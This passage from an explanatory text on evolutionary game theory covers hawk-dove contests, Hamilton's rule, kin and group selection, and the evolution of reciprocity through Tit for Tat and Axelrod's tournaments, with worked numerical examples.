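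Weapons appear to have evolved accordingly. In many animal groups, they began as small, dangerous spikes or fangs and became larger, more elaborate, and better suited to pushing and display. But the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps have remained efficient at killing.

Most models of contests treat the danger of a fight as fixed, although horns, muscles and aggression evolve too. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, let fighting ability evolve along with the probability of playing Hawk. An animal's ability affects its chance of winning a fight and the harm it suffers if it loses. Selection did not minimize the harm from fights, although they had thought it might. At the stable point, the probability of playing Hawk multiplied by the harm from losing a fight always equals the value of the prize. If the prize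 is worth 1 and losing does 4 units of harm, animals play Hawk a quarter of the time, and two Hawks meet in one contest in 16. If evolution doubled the harm from losing, they would play Hawk an eighth of the time, and two Hawks would meet in one contest in 64.

This result assumes that behaviour evolves much faster than fighting ability, so that animals always adjust to the current danger. It also assumes that the harm from losing a fight outweighs the benefit of winning, which is not true for honeybee queens. Under those assumptions, a species can evolve more dangerous weapons and suffer fewer injuries.

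## Altruism among relatives and others who tend to meet their own kind

An animal that retreats from a stronger rival keeps its chance of breeding later, but a honeybee worker that stings a mammal dies, and the rest of its colony benefits. When individuals meet at random, selection removes this kind of altruism because a helper in the donation game always earns *c* less than a non-helper. But if altruists meet one another more often than they would by chance, they receive more help than non-altruists, which can make up for the cost.

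### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that each member of a large population plays the donation game once, and that a share *x* of the population are altruists. With probability *r* an individual's partner is certain to be of its own type, and otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. An altruist then meets another altruist with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a non-altruist meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The average payoffs are:

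- altruist: *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − *c*
- non-altruist: *b*(1 − *r*)*x*

The altruist's advantage is *rb* − *c*. It does not depend on the share of altruists, so from any starting point altruism spreads if *rb* exceeds *c* and disappears if *rb* is less than *c*. Altruism is therefore an ESS of the game with assorted meetings exactly when *rb* > *c*. William Hamilton reached this condition in 1964 through a longer derivation based on family genetics, and biologists call it Hamilton's rule. Tudge, Brede and colleagues (2014) derive it from assorted meetings in a similar way in *Hamilton's Rule in Non-Additive Games*.

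If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an altruist's advantage among full siblings, for whom *r* is 1/2, is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so altruism is stable. Among cousins *r* is 1/8, so altruists do worse by 0.625. The table shows that the gap is the same whether altruists are rare or common.

| Share of altruists | Altruist, with a sibling | Non-altruist, with a sibling | Altruist, with a cousin | Non-altruist, with a cousin |
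|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.36 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 1.35 | 1.74 | 2.36 |

The value of 1/2 for siblings comes from inheritance. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, explain it with an imaginary species in which each animal has one copy of the gene and each child copies a parent at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and are the same type. Otherwise the second sibling copies the other parent, who is a random member of the population and is an altruist with probability *x*. So an altruist's sibling is an altruist with probability 1/2 + *x*/2.

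Relatedness, *r*, is the difference between an altruist's chance of having an altruist as a partner and a non-altruist's chance of having one. This is different from the proportion of genes that two animals share. If 90 per cent of a population carry a gene for altruism, two strangers will usually both carry it, but *r* between them is zero because altruists and non-altruists are equally likely to meet a carrier.

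Most animals inherit genes from both parents, but this doesn't change the result for siblings with the same father. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, considers a rare gene that affects how an animal treats a littermate. If the two have the same father with probability *s*, then *r* = 1/4 + *s*/4, which is 1/2 when mothers mate with one male and 1/4 when every sibling has a different father. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, altruism between siblings is stable only if more than a third of sibling pairs share a father.

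### Hawks and Doves in the same family

Hamilton wrote nearly ten years before Maynard Smith and Price applied their game theory to biology, and he thought of help as something an individual gives rather than as a game. In his scheme, an animal's inclusive fitness is the effect of its behaviour on its own fitness plus *r* times the effect on each relative's fitness. For an altruist in the donation game, the total is *rb* − *c*.

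Maynard Smith suggested in 1978 that biologists could analyze any game between relatives by adding *r* times the relative's payoff to each animal's own payoff and finding the ESS of the resulting game. A year later Grafen showed that this method gives the wrong answer for a population of pure Hawks and pure Doves. He instead calculated the payoff each type receives, given that it meets its own type more often than it would by chance. W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted his argument and called his measure personal fitness. As Bergstrom puts it, personal fitness counts the help an animal receives from its relatives, while inclusive fitness counts the help it gives them.

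When siblings compete for a prize worth 4 and an injury counts as −10, the two methods give different results. Grafen's method counts only a player's own payoff. In a population of Doves, a mutant Hawk has a Hawk for a sibling half the time. It earns −3 against a Hawk and 4 against a Dove, an average of 0.5. Doves earn 2, so Hawks cannot invade and their stable share is zero. The inclusive fitness method adds half of the sibling's payoff to the player's own. A Hawk that takes the prize from a Dove sibling scores 4 plus half of 0, which is 4. A Dove with a Dove sibling scores 2 plus half of 2, which is 3. Hawks therefore seem able to invade, and their stable share by this method is 13 per cent.

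The inclusive fitness calculation goes wrong because it treats the sibling's behaviour as fixed. A gene that makes an animal a Hawk has a one-in-two chance of making its sibling a Hawk too, and two Hawks injure each other. This error doesn't matter in the donation game, because the effects of a gift on giver and recipient don't depend on what the recipient does.

Grafen also found that inclusive fitness gives the right answer when animals randomise. Suppose a mutation raises the probability of playing Hawk from 13 to 14 per cent. A sibling with the same mutation also plays Hawk slightly more often, but the mutation causes both to play Hawk in only one contest in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), which is too few to matter. Siblings that randomise should play Hawk 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for unrelated animals.

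In populations of fixed types, the stable share of Hawks is *V*/*C* − *r*/(1 − *r*), where *V* is the value of the prize, *C* the cost of an injury and *r* the relatedness. When *V*/*C* is 0.4, the share among cousins is 26 per cent, and Hawks disappear once *r* reaches 2/7. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, added a third type, which watches other animals' fights, attacks recent losers and avoids recent winners. When the prize was valuable enough compared with the cost of an injury, this type was most common at intermediate relatedness. Very close relatives gain most by not fighting, so Doves took over.

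### Neighbours

Animals that stay near their birthplace meet relatives without having to recognise them. Nowak and Robert May studied a simple version of this in 1992. Each square of a large grid holds one player, who always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns *T* from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. Each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, and its square then takes the strategy of the highest scorer among these nine.

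A block of four cooperators surrounded by defectors grows if *T* is below 2, because each cooperator scores 4, counting itself and its three companions, while the defectors beside them touch at most two cooperators and score at most 2*T*. A block of nine defectors surrounded by cooperators grows from its corners if *T* is above 1.8, because each corner defector touches five cooperators and scores 5*T*, while cooperators further away score 9.

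When *T* is between 1.8 and 2, blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors grow, break up and re-form indefinitely. In May's *Necessity and Chance*, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318. If the population mixed at random, that share would fall to zero.

This outcome depends on the details of the model. Letting players play against themselves helps cooperators, because a defector earns nothing from playing itself. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) reproduced Nowak and May's simulations, then let some players use rules other than copying the best neighbour, and found much less cooperation. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out five possible regimes for players with four neighbours, ranging from a complete takeover by defectors to a majority of cooperators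 grouped in large areas. Hauert found that spatial structure helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only over a small range of payoffs.

One reason for such mixed results is that neighbours compete with each other as well as helping each other. Suppose an altruist gives up *c* offspring so that a neighbour can have *b* more. If the area can support only a fixed number of animals, the extra *b* − *c* offspring displace the same number of their neighbours' offspring. Let *R* be the altruist's relatedness to those it displaces. Its gene then gains only if

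*rb* − *c* − *R*(*b* − *c*) > 0

If the altruist is as closely related to the animals it displaces as to the one it helps, the left-hand side is −*c*(1 − *r*), which is negative however large the benefit. Altruism between full siblings with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 survives only if *R* is below 1/4. In 1992, Peter Taylor, and separately David Sloan Wilson and his colleagues, showed that local competition can cancel the benefits of helping neighbours. Van Veelen and colleagues consider this the most important advance in understanding kin selection, the spread of genes through their effects on relatives.

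The same effect explains a result for networks. If individuals die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the vacant place, weak selection favours cooperation when *b*/*c* exceeds the number of neighbours each individual has. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each individual must have fewer than three neighbours. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists this as one of five ways cooperation can evolve. But if fitter individuals reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, the network does not help cooperators, because they compete directly with the neighbours they help.

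### Green beards

Altruists could also recognize each other by a visible sign. Hamilton considered this in 1964, and Richard Dawkins later illustrated it with a gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else with one. In a population that meets at random, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, these altruists gain 2 whenever they meet each other and nothing otherwise. Beardless animals always gain nothing, so the gene spreads even if its bearers share no recent ancestor.

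A mutant that grows the beard but does not help can undermine this. It receives help from every altruist it meets and never loses *c*, so it always does better than they do. Selection then replaces the altruists with impostors, and the beard no longer identifies altruists. Green-beard altruism can last only if the beard and the helping are hard to separate.

In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross described a gene variant in the red fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, called *b*, that benefits its bearers by harming queens that lack it. In colonies with many egg-laying queens, all of these queens carry one copy of *b* and one of its alternative, *B*. When a queen with two copies of *B* starts to lay eggs, workers that carry *b* recognise her by smell and kill her. The *b* variant cannot replace *B* completely, because females with two copies of *b* usually die before they reproduce. Geneticists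 later found that *b* is part of a block of more than 600 genes that almost always pass to offspring together. If different genes in the block control the smell and the killing, an ant can't easily inherit one without the other.

In budding yeast, the same protein marks a cell as a cooperator and provides the help. Kevin Verstrepen's group reported in 2008 that cells with an active *FLO1* gene make a sticky surface protein that binds them into clumps. Making the protein slows growth, but cells inside a clump survive alcohol and antifungal drugs better because the outer cells shield them. The protein sticks to sugars on the wall of any yeast cell, so the clump also catches some cells that do not make it. But two producers hold each other more tightly, and most non-producers end up outside.

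### Evidence from ants, squirrels and bacteria

Sterile workers are the most extreme example of altruism, and explaining them was one of Hamilton's main aims. In ants, bees and wasps, a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to each daughter, so full sisters are related by 3/4. A worker is related to her own offspring by only 1/2, and Hamilton thought this difference might explain why sterile workers have evolved so often in these insects. But a worker is related to her brothers by only 1/4, so if the colony raises equal numbers of each sex, her average relatedness to her siblings is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring.

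A worker's average relatedness to her siblings depends on how often the queen mates. If the queen mates once, a worker loses nothing genetically by raising a sibling in place of each offspring of her own, so any advantage in helping at an established nest can favour staying. If the queen mates with many males, a worker is related to her sisters by only 1/4, as she is to her brothers, and would have to raise two siblings to make up for each offspring she gave up.

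William Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2008 with mating records for 267 species of ants, bees and wasps that have workers. They reconstructed the family trees of eight groups in which workers had evolved independently, and found that the ancestral queens mated with a single male in all eight. Queens that mate with many males appeared only later, in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate. Hamilton's rule predicts this pattern if relatedness matters most while workers can still breed instead of helping. But many solitary insects also mate once, so single mating cannot be sufficient to produce workers.

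North American red squirrels live alone, but females occasionally adopt orphaned pups. Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues reported in 2010 that they had recorded only five females doing so in nearly twenty years of observing a population in the Yukon. All the orphans were relatives, such as nieces, nephews or grandchildren. An extra pup reduces the survival of a female's own young, especially in a larger litter. Gorrell and colleagues estimated this cost and found that females had adopted only when *rb* exceeded it. Five cases are few, but for most of the females that could have adopted, the cost would have exceeded *rb*, and those females did not adopt.

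Experimenters can set relatedness directly in bacteria. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that bind iron, which any nearby cell can absorb. In a 2004 study, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling used a strain that makes these molecules and a mutant that does not. In high-relatedness cultures, a single clone founded each tube, so producers shared iron only with other producers, while in low-relatedness cultures two clones founded each tube. The researchers also varied the competition between tubes. Under global competition, tubes that grew more cells contributed more to the next round, while under local competition every tube contributed equally. Producers did better when relatedness was high, but relatedness had less effect when competition was local.

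### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

For decades, most biologists had explained sterile workers by relatedness. Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson rejected this explanation in *Evolution of eusociality* (2010), arguing that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow conditions. In their view, a gene that keeps daughters at the nest spreads if queens with helpers leave enough additional offspring, and the close relatedness of colony members results from family life rather than causing altruism.

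Several groups of biologists replied in *Nature* in 2011. The largest reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, had 137 authors, who called inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". They also cited the theory's successful predictions. For example, it predicts that workers will favour sisters over brothers more strongly when the queen has mated only once, and in some ants, colonies with a once-mated queen do raise a higher proportion of females.

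Whether Hamilton's rule is general depends partly on how one defines *b* and *c*. A game in which partners must act together shows why. In the stag hunt, two animals can bring down large prey only if both try:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 7 | 1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 4 | 4 |

If siblings play this game and 10 per cent of the population hunt stag, a stag hunter's sibling also hunts stag with probability 0.55. Stag hunters then earn 4.3 on average and hare hunters earn 4, so stag hunting spreads.

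One way to measure *b* and *c* is to work out how payoffs would change if one animal changed its behaviour and its partner did not. Averaged over the population, switching from hare to stag lowers the animal's own payoff by 2.4 and raises its partner's by 0.6. Half of 0.6 is less than 2.4, so Hamilton's rule gives the wrong answer. van Veelen and colleagues show that, with this definition, the rule is reliable in general only if the effect of each act does not depend on what the partner does, as in the donation game. It is also reliable when mutations change behaviour only slightly, for the same reason that inclusive fitness worked for Hawks and Doves that randomise.

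The other way is to fit a straight-line statistical model to the animals' actual numbers of offspring. Here that gives *b* = 2.2 and *c* = 0.8, and half of 2.2 exceeds 0.8, so the rule correctly predicts that stag hunting spreads. Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of change when *b* and *c* are defined this way, but their values change as stag hunting becomes more common. When 90 per cent hunt stag, *b* is 3.8 and *c* is −0.8, although the rules of the game are the same. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that biologists must already know how the trait's frequency changed before they can calculate *b* and *c* this way, so the method makes no new predictions. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, points out that for the same reason no observation could contradict the rule.

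van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, proposed a way out. He showed that there is a version of the rule for every statistical model of how behaviour affects fitness, and that all of them give the right direction of selection. A biologist should therefore choose the version whose model fits the animals in question. For the stag hunt, the right model needs a term for what two stag hunters achieve only together. Hunting stag alone costs 3, and it does nothing for a partner that hunts hare. If both hunt stag, each gains an extra 6. Stag hunting spreads if

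6 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] > 3

The numbers 6 and 3 do not depend on the share of stag hunters, *x*. If *r* is zero, stag hunting spreads only once half the population does it. If *r* is 1/4, the threshold falls to a third, and among siblings any share is enough. Tudge and colleagues had already found this pattern and concluded that relatedness still favours cooperation in such games, even though no single *b* and *c* describe them.

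The journal's editors called van Veelen's paper valuable but "not entirely new", since David Queller had proposed the extra term in 1985. Its main contribution was to explain why both sides could think they were right. Nowak and his co-authors meant fixed costs and benefits, while their critics used the statistical definition. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* had already suggested that tests of the rule should allow for nonlinear effects. The dispute about sterile workers is partly separate because it concerns what caused them to evolve. Neither definition of *b* and *c* can settle that, but evidence about the mating habits of ancestral queens can help.

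### Kin selection and group selection

Maynard Smith opposed Wynne-Edwards's version of group selection, but some later theorists argued that altruism towards relatives is itself a kind of group selection. Price made it possible to compare the two with an equation that splits the change in a gene's frequency into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. Hamilton used the equation in 1975 to reinterpret his own theory of altruism towards relatives.

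Suppose siblings play the donation game in pairs, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and altruists make up half the population. Then 37.5 per cent of pairs consist of two altruists, 37.5 per cent of two non-altruists and 25 per cent of one of each. Two altruists earn 2 each and two non-altruists earn nothing. In a mixed pair the altruist earns −1 and its sibling earns 3. Price's equation gives +0.375 for the advantage of pairs with more altruists and −0.25 for the disadvantage of altruists within mixed pairs, a total of +0.125. If the pairs formed at random, the two effects would be +0.25 and −0.5, a total of −0.25.

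Kin selection theory gives the same totals. Multiplying *rb* − *c* by *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.25 here, gives +0.125 for siblings and −0.25 for random pairs. Relatedness makes pairs differ more from one another and leaves fewer mixed pairs in which non-altruists can exploit altruists. For games like this, the two theories are different ways of counting the same births and deaths.

In 2009, John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler studied *E. coli* engineered so that some of the bacteria made a substance that helped every cell in the tube resist an antibiotic. The producers' share fell in every tube, but tubes that started with more producers grew so much more that the producers' share of the whole population rose.

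This sort of group selection requires groups that differ. *Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom, 2002) shows that selfishness prevails if groups form at random and their members play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nowak listed group selection separately from kin selection among his five rules. In the model he used, a group splits when it reaches a maximum size *n*, and another group disappears each time. Cooperation spreads if *b*/*c* exceeds 1 + *n*/*m*, where *m* is the number of groups. Other theorists replied that the members of such groups descend from recent common ancestors, so the model is an example of kin selection.

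*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) found that altruists can spread from a small number even when migration between groups is high, if they help only when enough members of their group do the same. These altruists avoid most of the sacrifice in groups where few others help. Many theorists had concluded that even a modest amount of migration would prevent altruism, because it makes groups more alike.

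Groups of three or more can also differ in ways that relatedness does not capture. Van Veelen and colleagues give the example of a rock band that sounds good only if all three members rehearse. Suppose that rehearsing lowers a member's payoff by 1, a good concert raises it by 3, and half the population rehearse. If bands form at random, a quarter of rehearsers are in a band where everyone rehearses, so rehearsers lose 0.25 on average. If instead three quarters of bands have exactly one rehearser and the rest have three, half of rehearsers are in a good band, so rehearsers gain 0.5 on average. In both populations, half of a musician's bandmates rehearse on average, whether or not the musician does, so *r* is zero. Yet rehearsing dies out in the first population and spreads in the second, so predicting the outcome requires knowing the make-up of whole groups.

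## Cooperation through repeated meetings

When unrelated animals meet once, at random, selection removes those that help. But many animals deal with the same partner repeatedly, and a helper can regain what it lost if the partner later helps in return. Robert Trivers proposed this explanation of cooperation between non-relatives in 1971. In 1981, William Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled this kind of cooperation as a game and asked whether selection could preserve a strategy of returning help if one arose. Whether real animals use such strategies is a separate question.

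### Tit for Tat

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players play another round after each one with probability *w*. They play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, which is two when *w* is 0.5 and ten when *w* is 0.9. Repetition lets a strategy respond to the partner's earlier moves. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

The players must not know which round will be the last. If every pair played exactly ten rounds, nobody could retaliate for a defection in the tenth, so a mutant that defected only then would do better than residents that cooperated in every round. Once the mutant's strategy was common, another mutant could gain by defecting from the ninth round on. Selection would continue to undo cooperation in this way back to the first round, without any player thinking ahead.

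With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two Tit for Tat players earn 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A mutant that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so it does no better than the residents if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/2. Another mutant defects and cooperates in turn. Its cooperation in the second round makes Tit for Tat cooperate in the third, when the mutant defects again. It earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − *w*²), and it does no better than the residents if *w* ≥ 2/3. For other payoffs, the two thresholds are (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

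No other mutant needs checking, because Tit for Tat responds only to its partner's last move and returns to its starting state whenever its partner cooperates. At least one of the best strategies against it therefore makes the same choice whenever Tit for Tat is in the same state. That strategy must always cooperate, always defect or alternate between the two. So if *w* is at least 2/3, no mutant does better against Tit for Tat than Tit for Tat does against itself.

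The table shows the total payoffs to the strategy on the left when *w* = 0.9.

| | Against Tit for Tat | Against a defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

### How reciprocity can begin

A population of defectors also resists a lone Tit for Tat player, however long the game. That player loses the first round with every partner and earns 9, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that it can do better if it sometimes meets other members of a small Tit for Tat cluster. If a share *p* of its meetings are with other Tit for Tat players, it earns 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*). The cluster is too small to affect the defectors, who still earn 10, so Tit for Tat spreads if *p* is greater than 1/21. Relatives who live near each other could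 easily meet that often, and so could unrelated neighbours.

Without clustering, Tit for Tat spreads only once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population. This threshold is slightly higher than the one with clustering because defectors also gain from meeting Tit for Tat players.

A cluster of defectors can't invade a population of Tit for Tat players in the same way. The defectors score 10 against each other and 14 against the residents, who score 30 against each other. Axelrod and Hamilton compared this asymmetry to a ratchet that lets social evolution turn towards cooperation but not back.

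### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod also wanted to know how Tit for Tat would do among many strategies. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a 200-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the 14 entries played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Some entries were elaborate, including one that built a statistical model of its opponent and calculated the best reply. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score.

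Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, this time without telling the entrants how long the games would be. He received 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists. Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat again, and it won again. Axelrod then calculated what would happen in a series of further tournaments if each program appeared in proportion to its earlier success, and Tit for Tat eventually displaced all the others.

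Tit for Tat never outscores its partner in a game, because it defects only after its partner has. It won by earning good scores with many partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, and forgiving after retaliating once.

In 1981, Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can begin among defectors, do well among many other strategies and resist invasion once established, as long as partners are likely enough to meet again. They added that the players don't need brains. Bacteria inherit responses to the chemicals around them, and through these responses they react to their neighbours and affect their neighbours' fitness. But bacteria probably can't tell one neighbour from another or remember a long series of events, so reciprocity between them requires something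 to keep the same partners together, such as constant contact. Axelrod and Hamilton also speculated that microbes living harmlessly in a host should start to exploit it when it is badly injured or old, because the relationship is about to end. Some normally harmless gut bacteria do cause dangerous infections when the gut is perforated.

Later work has shown how much Tit for Tat's victories depended on the other entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the second tournament's programs, 63 by their count, and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so different random choices could have produced a different winner in 1980. Borufsen's program usually behaves like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of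 long runs of retaliation. The entrants had seen the results of the first tournament, and many designed their programs to resemble Tit for Tat or cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves, which favoured a strategy that returns cooperation.

When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer strategies, Tit for Tat still won most of the tournaments. But it fell behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth, when 1 per cent of all programs' moves were reversed. In a tournament of 272 strategies without such errors, Borufsen's did best of the original programs, in sixteenth place. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen by computer rather than designing them by hand. The leading programs cooperated with each other but also took advantage of weaker opponents, and Tit for Tat can't take advantage of anyone.

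### Why Tit for Tat is not an ESS

Tit for Tat is not an ESS, even when *w* is high. Neither it nor a mutant that always cooperates ever defects first, so the two behave identically, and each earns 30 against either strategy when *w* is 0.9. The second ESS condition therefore fails, and unconditional cooperators can become common by drift. Selection may even favour them. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that Tit for Tat has to spend energy interpreting its partner's last move, and unconditional cooperators do not.

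Defectors earn 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a Tit for Tat player, so they can invade once more than 4/9 of the population cooperates unconditionally. The outcome then depends on how many Tit for Tat players remain. If they are still two fifths of the population, their share grows while the defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators, and the Tit for Tat players then drive the defectors out. If they are only one twentieth, the defectors take over before Tit for Tat can recover.

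Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every pure strategy has a similar weakness. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible series of moves, but most of those series never occur in a population where everyone uses it. A mutant that differs only in how it responds to the series that never occur does as well as the residents. If a third strategy brings about one of those series, the mutant may do better than the residents.

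Suppose most of a population plays Tit for Tat and some animals play Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The two strategies behave identically until a mutant appears that defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit for Tat retaliates, and it and the mutant take turns defecting for the rest of the game. When *w* is 0.9, Tit for Tat earns about 23.7 against the mutant. Tit for Two Tats earns 27, because it overlooks the first defection and both players cooperate from then on. Tit for Two Tats therefore gains on Tit for Tat as long as new mutants of this kind keep appearing.

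This seemed to contradict Axelrod and Hamilton, who had called Tit for Tat evolutionarily stable, but part of the disagreement was about what "stable" meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares the definitions. Axelrod required only that no mutant earn more against the residents than they earn against each other, which makes the strategy a Nash equilibrium with itself. Boyd and Lorberbaum also required that, if a mutant earns the same against the residents as they earn against each other, the residents do at least as well as the mutant against every possible third strategy. In 1995, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak took a middle position, in which a mutant may persist as long as selection doesn't help it spread. By this standard, infinitely many strategies are stable, including Tit for Tat when *w* is high enough.

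Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, concluded that part of Axelrod's account was false but its main intuition was right in one sense. They asked how common a strategy must be for selection to preserve it, whatever the rest of the population does. Strategies that cooperate but retaliate against defection need the smallest share of the population, so they become established more easily and are less likely to disappear.

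Repeated meetings make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, if *w* is high enough, a Nash equilibrium can support any level of cooperation that gives both players more than mutual defection. Suppose every animal cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, but defects forever if its partner breaks this pattern. When *w* is 0.9, the residents earn 20.5, and a mutant that defects from the start earns 14. Nobody can gain by breaking the pattern, even though everyone would earn 30 by cooperating in every round. Universal defection is also an equilibrium at every value of *w*.

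### What mistakes change

In 1989, Robert Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be an ESS if players sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes eventually produce every possible series of moves, so two strategies that would respond differently to one of them no longer earn the same payoff. To be an ESS, the strategy must be the only best reply to itself after every series of moves. Boyd showed that always defecting meets this requirement, and so does a modified version of Tit for Tat.

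The original Tit for Tat retaliates after a mistaken defection even when overlooking it would earn more. Suppose both players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. If its partner retaliates, they take turns defecting, and from the next round the partner earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the partner overlooks the mistake, it earns 3 in each of those rounds. Overlooking it is better when *w*, the probability of another meeting, is above 2/3, which is also the range in which Tit for Tat does better than a mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating.

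The table shows what happens when two players use the same strategy and player A defects by mistake in the second round. In each cell, A's move comes first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Tit for Tat | Win–Stay Lose–Shift | Contrite Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
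| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Tit for Tat players continue to take turns until another mistake interrupts them. They earn 2.5 a round on average instead of 3.

Win–Stay Lose–Shift repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. This strategy also keeps unconditional cooperators from drifting into the population. If it defects by mistake against one of them, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, so it does better than they do.

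Contrite Tit for Tat, the modified version, keeps track of which player is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. After the mistake, A has lost its good standing, so it cooperates while B retaliates. B keeps its good standing because it was provoked. A's cooperation restores its own good standing, so both players cooperate from the fourth round on.

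Win–Stay Lose–Shift recovers quickly from mistakes, but it is vulnerable to defectors because it keeps returning to cooperation. A defector earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds against it. When *w* is 0.9, this totals 31.1, slightly more than the 30 that residents earn from each other. In the donation game with the same *w*, Win–Stay Lose–Shift resists defectors only if the benefit of help is more than 2.1 times its cost. Contrite Tit for Tat needs a benefit only 1.1 times the cost, because it stops cooperating with a defector after the first round. However, it depends on both players agreeing about what happened. If B wrongly believes that A has defected, B retaliates, A considers this unprovoked, and the two alternate defections, as two Tit for Tat players would.

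These results also depend on both players moving at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that Win–Stay Lose–Shift is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game when the benefit of cooperation is large enough and errors are rare. If the players move in turn and remember only the last round, strategies that sustain cooperation must sometimes respond randomly to mutual defection, and none of them is an ESS.

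### Why cooperation rises and falls

Most of these results consider one resident strategy and one mutant, but real populations can change in several steps. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes indirect invasions, in which a mutant that earns the same payoff as the residents spreads by chance and allows a third strategy to invade. The sequence from Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation to defection is an indirect invasion, because defectors could not have invaded Tit for Tat directly.

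A population of defectors can leave its equilibrium in the same way. Suppose one mutant defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns 10, as they do, and can become more common by chance. A second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. It earns only 8.1 from a defector, but 27 from the first mutant, which starts to cooperate in the second round. If more than about a tenth of the population plays the first mutant's strategy, the second mutant earns more than 10 and spreads.

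García and van Veelen proved that such a path exists out of every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if players make no mistakes and enough strategies are available. They tested the theory by simulating populations in which mutation could make strategies more complicated without a set limit. In a population of 512 that started with defection, the average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as one equilibrium replaced another. Axelrod had already seen cooperation collapse and recover in a 1987 simulation of no more than 150 generations, and a 1991 study found similar cycles in runs of up to 90,000 generations. In a 1993 study by David Fogel, cooperation emerged among defectors, but most runs lasted only 200 generations, too few to show whether it would later collapse.

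Mistakes make an ESS possible but do not necessarily end these cycles. If players make one mistake in every thousand moves and games last ten rounds on average, only about one game in fifty includes a mistake. Selection against a mutant that handles mistakes worse is then weak, and drift can overcome it in a finite population.

### Mutation and memory

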